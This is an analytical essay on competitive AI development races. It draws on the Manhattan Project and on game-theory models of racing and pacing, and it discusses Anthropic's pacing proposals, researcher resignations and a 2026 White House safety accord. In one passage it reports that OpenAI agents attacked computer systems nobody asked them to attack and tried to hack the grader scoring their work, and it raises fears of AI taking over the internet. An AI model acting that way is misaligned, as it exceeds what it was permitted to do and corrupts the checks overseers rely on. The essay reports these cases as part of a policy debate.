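People have raced to build a dangerous technology before because they feared who else might build it first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilárd wrote to President Roosevelt to urge American work on an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one. Szilárd had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years because of what it could lead to. The same fear of a German bomb brought many other scientists into the Manhattan Project.

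In June 1942 Germany decided against a serious attempt to build an atomic bomb. Belfield (2022) recounts in *Are you really in a race?* that German experts expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and that the country was short of materials and workers. Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading scientist, also could not promise that a nuclear explosion wouldn't set fire to the atmosphere. The Americans did not know about Germany's decision. They achieved their first chain reaction that December, and at their project's peak they spent 0.4% of national income on it in a year.

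The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that a chain reaction was possible and at first told nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the danger of a German bomb outweighed the danger of speaking. Bostrom and colleagues say that Rotblat set off Britain's bomb project by confiding in his own colleagues, and they use him as a possible example of the unilateralist's curse.

He later joined the Americans at Los Alamos, where he soon suspected that the Germans could not be close, since even the Americans were finding the work so slow. He stayed anyway because, in a recollection quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut". Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up long before, and he resigned. According to Holdren in *Retrospective*, he was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds at that point. Belfield,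 citing Ellsberg, writes that officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why he had resigned.

The other scientists carried on after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test took place that July. By the time of the surrender, they had spent years on the problem and were close to solving it, and the war with Japan was another reason to finish. Readers of Belfield's essay drew a second warning from this, that people who join a race because of a rival may not leave when the rival drops out.

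Belfield agrees that the scientists were arguably right to begin, given what they knew, and *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) takes the same view. But he argues that better intelligence in 1942 could have spared them the race. He compares the case to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American experts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles by about 1960. A 1961 estimate found that it had four, while the United States had about forty.

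One reader objected that Belfield had chosen two cases that suited his argument. Governments have also underestimated their rivals, as when the United States expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb. Belfield answered that he meant to offer a cautionary tale, not to show which error is more common, so a developer can't use the history to tell which way it is likely to be wrong.

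Checking on a rival doesn't always make a race safer, either. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) models a race in which states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are nearly level cut safety drastically to win. Sharing this information lowers the risk overall, except when a small lead makes victory very likely. Winner-takes-all AI, as Tan describes it, would be such a case.

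The comparison with AI is imperfect. The scientists feared that a German bomb would work, not that Germany would be careless. AI developers also know that their rivals exist, because those rivals sell products and publish results, but their belief that those rivals are careless can go out of date. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI in December 2020, before it had a safety framework and well before it had paused training over a security failure. They may still be right that OpenAI is less careful than they are. A single fact could remove Rotblat's reason for being at Los Alamos, and he went home when he learned it. The belief that a rival is less careful is much harder to disprove, unless the developer says in advance how careful the rival would have to become before the developer slowed down.

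## What can a developer who believes alignment is hard do other than race?

C estimates that the risk of catastrophe is 50% if it holds back and K does not, 45% if both race, and 10% if both go slowly. Holding back therefore adds at most five percentage points of risk, and it would lower the expected risk if it had more than a one-in-eight chance of leading K to slow down as well.

C could also negotiate while racing. If it has a 10% chance of reaching an agreement before the race does any damage, the expected risk is 41.5%, and holding back is better only if it raises the chance of an agreement above about 21%. The choice therefore depends largely on whether a developer has more influence over its rivals from inside the race or from outside it. CA23 lists commercial success as a point in Anthropic's favour because it helps so much in influencing policy.

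### Leaving

In a letter of October 2026, Bengio asked staff who put safety first to leave the frontier companies, arguing partly from his own career. He writes that for a long time he played down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would find a fix in time. After ChatGPT came out, he could no longer reassure himself this way.

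His story resembles what Zarkesh noticed in himself after leaving Anthropic. It is a good reason to be wary when an insider concludes that staying is best, but it doesn't show that leaving helps.

Two researchers had already left Anthropic. Coxon, who left in September, said that Anthropic and OpenAI both cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team less than two weeks earlier. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes the dilemma that many safety researchers feel their companies face. If the companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they carry on, they may take part in enormous harm.

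The fear of replacement should count more in some jobs than in others. Losing a safety researcher may make a company less safe, while losing someone who works on capabilities makes it a little slower. By C's figures, each percentage point C loses from its chance of winning adds 0.3 points to the overall risk, and each point of extra danger in C's AI adds 0.5. Neither kind of departure helps if nothing else changes, so the case for leaving depends on its effects outside the company.

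Bengio addressed staff across the frontier companies, and if enough of them left, every company would have to slow down. But the staff most likely to listen to him are the worried ones, and a company that loses all of them will carry on with people who see less need for care.

Benton's next job, at the outside evaluator METR, addresses part of this difficulty. He thinks politicians won't find the will to restrain AI while outsiders can't see what the companies are doing, since a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report accidents and near misses, and submit their safety frameworks to independent assessment. He thinks even holding progress at today's pace could be a win. But METR can see inside only the companies that let it in, so his plan works better if some frontier developers are willing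 to do that.

A whole company that stopped would attract more attention but take a bigger gamble. If K kept racing as hard, C's withdrawal would raise the risk from 45% to 60%. Assuming the risk would fall to 10% if K slowed down in response, C would need more than a 30% chance of that response for its exit to reduce the expected risk. Before C joined the race, the threshold was only 12.5%. K might also become stronger by hiring C's engineers.

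### Racing while trying to end the race

If C does race, it should probably put its effort into reaching an agreement. By C's own estimates, joining the race saves five points and an agreement would save another 35, so raising the chance of an agreement by about 14 percentage points would save as much as racing does.

Soares reaches a similar conclusion on moral grounds. He writes that anyone who sets out to build superintelligence takes on a greater responsibility "to do everything in your power to change the circumstances", whether or not racing more safely than the competition is a good enough excuse.

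Soares thinks Amodei fails this test even in interviews. In September the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei talked about Coxon's resignation instead and insisted that Coxon wasn't mainly worried about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost at once. This is a serious complaint if public alarm is one of the few things that could make K slow down. But in October Anthropic warned investors about existential risk in its prospectus, when it had a strong commercial reason to sound calm.

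On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, a group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for regulation that served its own interests. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, led the effort, and more than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) fairly describes the signatories as a rare coalition, since they include both Soares and Guillaume Verdon, who is best known for wanting AI to advance as fast as possible.

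Under the "better us than them" argument, a developer should warn about a technology while racing to build it, so pointing out that Anthropic does both doesn't refute its position. The charge that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges matters more, because it bears on whether Anthropic is the more careful developer, though "quietly" seems unfair, since the company published its reasons at length. The signatories also don't say what Anthropic should do instead. If the company that talks most about the danger gets the most criticism for racing, its rivals may learn to talk about the danger less.

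Amodei's plan for pacing is his own attempt to change the circumstances. In his September essay, he gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. Since about the summer, AI had been improving drastically faster, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. Then a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the grader scoring their work. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

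In 2023, he thought a slowdown made little sense because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't deceive or plan well enough to be worth studying for such problems. He compares doing so to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show these problems. He believes that if a slowdown gained even a year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, researchers could use the time to make a disaster much less likely.

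His plan has three parts, which need not come in strict order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives a team of outsiders lasting access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
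- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately and left the other two parts to negotiation. In November, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and regulate the pace of frontier AI development.

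He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

I find these reasons uneven. The benefits are real, and a pause would delay cures for people who are ill now; Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The point about authoritarian states counts against stopping alone, but much less against a pause that includes China, whose cooperation he wants anyway. A pause and a speed limit may also differ less in feasibility than he suggests. To enforce a pause, inspectors mainly have to find out whether anyone is training a large model, while a speed limit requires them to work out how fast each company is going. Companies would give up more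 under a pause, though, so they would be more tempted to cheat. Amodei's promise to stop would carry more weight if he said what evidence would change his mind.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's strategy is to race to superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top on safety, and that it draws its rivals into both races. This could be worthwhile if Anthropic's safety standards were high enough to make superintelligence safe. Mowshowitz thinks they are "woefully inadequate", so rivals copy Anthropic's speed without gaining enough protection.

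Another problem with a leader's call for pacing is that a limit on everyone's speed tends to keep developers in their current order, so K can treat the call as an attempt to protect the leader's position. CA23 gives K another reason for suspicion by interpreting Anthropic's strategy as a plan to race to the most capable AI it can control, use its lead to do alignment research, and then finish the job and gamble on a *pivotal act*, a single drastic step that would settle the world's AI problem. Anthropic doesn't describe its strategy this way, but a rival that believed CA23 would see little point in a slowdown that left Anthropic ahead.

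### Promising to yield

A developer can leave the race without negotiating by making a promise like the one in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which commits the company to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that gets close to AGI first, and to assist it instead. The details would depend on the case, but the charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

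The clause applies only if OpenAI accepts that another project shares its values, takes safety seriously, is close to AGI, and will get there first. OpenAI makes these judgements about itself and its rival, and no outsider can overrule them. OpenAI has given no public sign of ever invoking the clause. When Anthropic pulled ahead in coding, OpenAI set out to win back the lead.

The timing condition may soon be met, given how much AI research the companies' models now do. But a company that thinks its rival could succeed within two years will probably think the same of itself. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, by Amodei's estimate, so each can believe until very late that it will be first. If two equally advanced companies had both signed such a clause, each could wait for the other to yield.

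Disagreement about risk makes yielding even harder. C won't yield to K, because C doesn't think K is safety-conscious. K has no safety reason to yield to C, because K thinks the risk is 1% whoever wins. The clause is most likely to work between two developers who trust each other's methods. They have the least to fear from each other, but they could still gain from it. In the earlier example, C's AI carries a 30% risk if K races too and a 20% risk if K doesn't, so a developer that stepped aside for an equally careful rival might cut the risk by about ten percentage points.

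K might still yield for money. Racing against C gives K an even chance of a prize it values at 10, so K would do better to accept anything more than half the prize and let C build alone. C doesn't want the prize, so it could offer K all of it. The disagreement makes a deal easier because each side gives up something the other values more.

Such an offer is hard to make believable. K would need some way to make C pay after C had built advanced AI, when C might be the most powerful organisation in the world. Real cautious developers also have shareholders, who do want the prize. And a share of the profits won't reassure a company that fears a rival's power as much as its carelessness, as the founders of OpenAI did with DeepMind.

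### Slowing down together

In the C and K table, K scores 4 whether both race or both go slowly, and gains from racing only while C is going slowly. If K expected C to notice and match it immediately, K would gain nothing by racing, and a small share of C's prize would be enough to make going slowly the better choice. C's threat to match is credible because C prefers racing to letting K race alone.

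Fudenberg and Koh work out when this kind of restraint can hold between two companies that care only about profit. In their model, a company's profits rise as its own AI improves and fall as its rival's improves. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the companies can improve their AI. There is no danger as long as safety research can handle the more capable company's AI. Beyond that point, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

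The companies' main choice is between racing and pacing. In racing, both go as fast as they can forever. In pacing, two equally advanced companies race only until they reach the limit set by safety research, then advance together as fast as that limit moves. A company that gets ahead may stop and wait, as described earlier.

| Danger from racing | What can last |
|---|---|
| Low | Racing only |
| Intermediate | Either racing or pacing |
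| High | Pacing only |

Suppose, for illustration, that profits grow by 10% a year if both companies race and by 5% if both keep to the speed of safety research. Under the model's formula, two evenly matched companies do better by pacing together once racing carries an average risk of disaster above about 5% a year, because the risk then outweighs the growth lost by pacing. Stable pacing also requires that neither company can gain by breaking away.

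At intermediate risk, both companies race if each expects the other to, but they can both hold back if each expects that instead. A public promise to hold back could therefore help even if nobody enforced it. At high risk, the racing pattern no longer holds, because a company that is ahead would rather stop and wait, even if its rival never slows down.

Faster safety research, a greater danger and more patient companies all favour pacing. But companies may still race at some levels of risk even if safety research moves almost as fast as they can. A pause also doesn't remove the danger at once, because safety research still has to catch up with the models that already exist.

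Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a company can hide its progress for a fixed period before deploying it. The longer that period, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to abandon restraint. This is the best theoretical argument for embedded evaluators, who could see a company speeding up before any product appeared. But if only C lets evaluators in, they may reassure K that C isn't cheating, while C, which worried mainly about K, still won't know how fast K is moving.

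Roussel and colleagues study rival states, which can either race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause to make their work as safe as possible. Pausing only slows a state down, so it can still win if it is far enough ahead. Their results depend mainly on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning, and on how far one state is ahead of the other.

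They find four situations. In "safe harmony", both sides fear a catastrophe so much that each pauses whatever the other does. In "preemption", both race because each fears losing more than it fears catastrophe, which happens most easily when they are almost tied. In "trust", each will pause only if it believes the other will too. In "subversion", the leader pauses while the other side races.

Both sides in the last case face the same catastrophe, but one is ahead. The leader is likely to win even after slowing down for safety, so it has little reason to gamble. The laggard would almost certainly lose if both were careful, but racing recklessly gives it a small chance of overtaking. An outsider who saw only their behaviour might conclude that the laggard was less worried about AI, when it might just be further behind.

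The leader can still reduce the risk by pausing. If, for illustration, the laggard has a one-in-five chance of overtaking and only the winner's AI can do harm, the risk is 3%, compared with 15% if both race. This weighs against the common claim that pausing alone is pointless. But the lead must be large enough to survive the pause, and today's leading American companies are closer to level, in which case the model more often predicts that both sides race.

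Roussel and colleagues also find that restraint becomes easier when losing the race would be less bad or when nobody is sure what building superintelligence would take. They think public attitudes are moving in the right direction, citing polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

### When the two sides see different risks

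Fudenberg and Koh give both companies the same risk of disaster, and Roussel and colleagues give both states the same 15% risk. But C and K differ on this point, so the rest of this discussion is inference that goes beyond what either model shows.

In the example with the 5% threshold, suppose C puts the danger from racing at 20% a year and K puts it at 1%. C thinks pacing is worthwhile and K doesn't. K will race, and C's restraint can't persuade it otherwise, since K doesn't expect to lose anything by racing. If the two companies are level, C can't reduce the danger by stopping, because K's model will set the frontier anyway. Whether a joint slowdown is possible therefore depends on the less worried company's estimate.

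C and K don't have to agree, though. If K raised its estimate from 1% to 8%, it would still be far less worried than C, but both would be above the threshold. C may do best to produce evidence that could move K that far, such as a demonstration of a dangerous failure in K's own model. Trying to convert K to C's view of extinction would take longer and probably fail.

Believing that its rival is careless can make a developer less willing to pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing pattern, a leader can let its rival catch up because a given level of capability is equally dangerous in anyone's hands. But C thinks K's AI is twice as dangerous as its own, so it sees letting K catch up as harmful in itself. The saviour premium could therefore stop C from pausing even when it had a lead and was frightened of what it was building.

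In Roussel and colleagues' model, disagreement about how hard alignment is would probably make the subversion case more common if the confident developer were behind, because a laggard that sees little danger will race for a smaller chance of winning. If the confident developer were ahead, a worried laggard might hold back and let the leader win, unless it thought the leader was careless.

### What rivals have agreed on so far

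OpenAI's publication of perplexity figures for its models is a small test of whether developers who disagree can still cooperate. Perplexity is another way to express *loss*, the prediction error that pretraining reduces. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a perplexity of 7.4, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 7.4 equally likely continuations of a text. At a loss of 1.9, perplexity falls to 6.7. A series of these figures gives rivals a rough idea of how fast OpenAI is progressing.

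A company doesn't need to believe in catastrophe to publish its models' loss, so a confident developer could do it too. If several did, they could start to check one another's pace, which would shorten the period of secrecy that makes breaking away attractive. The figures would be comparable only if the companies tested their models on the same text, and each could still leave out its best model. Loss is also a poor guide to skills that a model picks up in later training, including many of those that worry Amodei.

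Disclosure can also backfire. In the Armstrong model, teams that could see a rival close behind cut corners, but they had no way to make agreements with each other. Sharing information is therefore safer as part of a deal to slow down than as an opening gesture. If Zarkesh is right that OpenAI meant the figures as a peace offering, Anthropic's cool response wasted an opportunity.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a bigger test of whether developers who disagree about the danger can agree on precautions. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed it in late September 2026, making voluntary promises of internal controls, audits and board oversight. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended the meeting, so the group included both people who fear extinction and people who have mocked that fear.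 Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs confidence that the technology works as intended. A developer can accept audits for that reason without sharing any of Amodei's worries.

The Accord shows that companies with very different views of the risk can agree on checks, but not that they can agree on speed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If audits cut the risk from K's AI in a race from 60% to 50%, the overall risk would fall from 45% to 40%. That would double the benefit C gets from joining, but the risk would still be far above the 10% they could reach if both slowed down.

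Competition law is one reason companies find it easier to agree on audits than on delays. Rivals who agree to delay better products can look like a cartel, and Benton warns that companies that agreed to restrain themselves would currently risk antitrust liability. Amodei likewise thinks some useful kinds of coordination need government support. Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering giving the Accord legal force, which would make the audits compulsory for K as well as C. But K could pass every audit and still race, unless the law also included something like the speed limit in Amodei's November outline.
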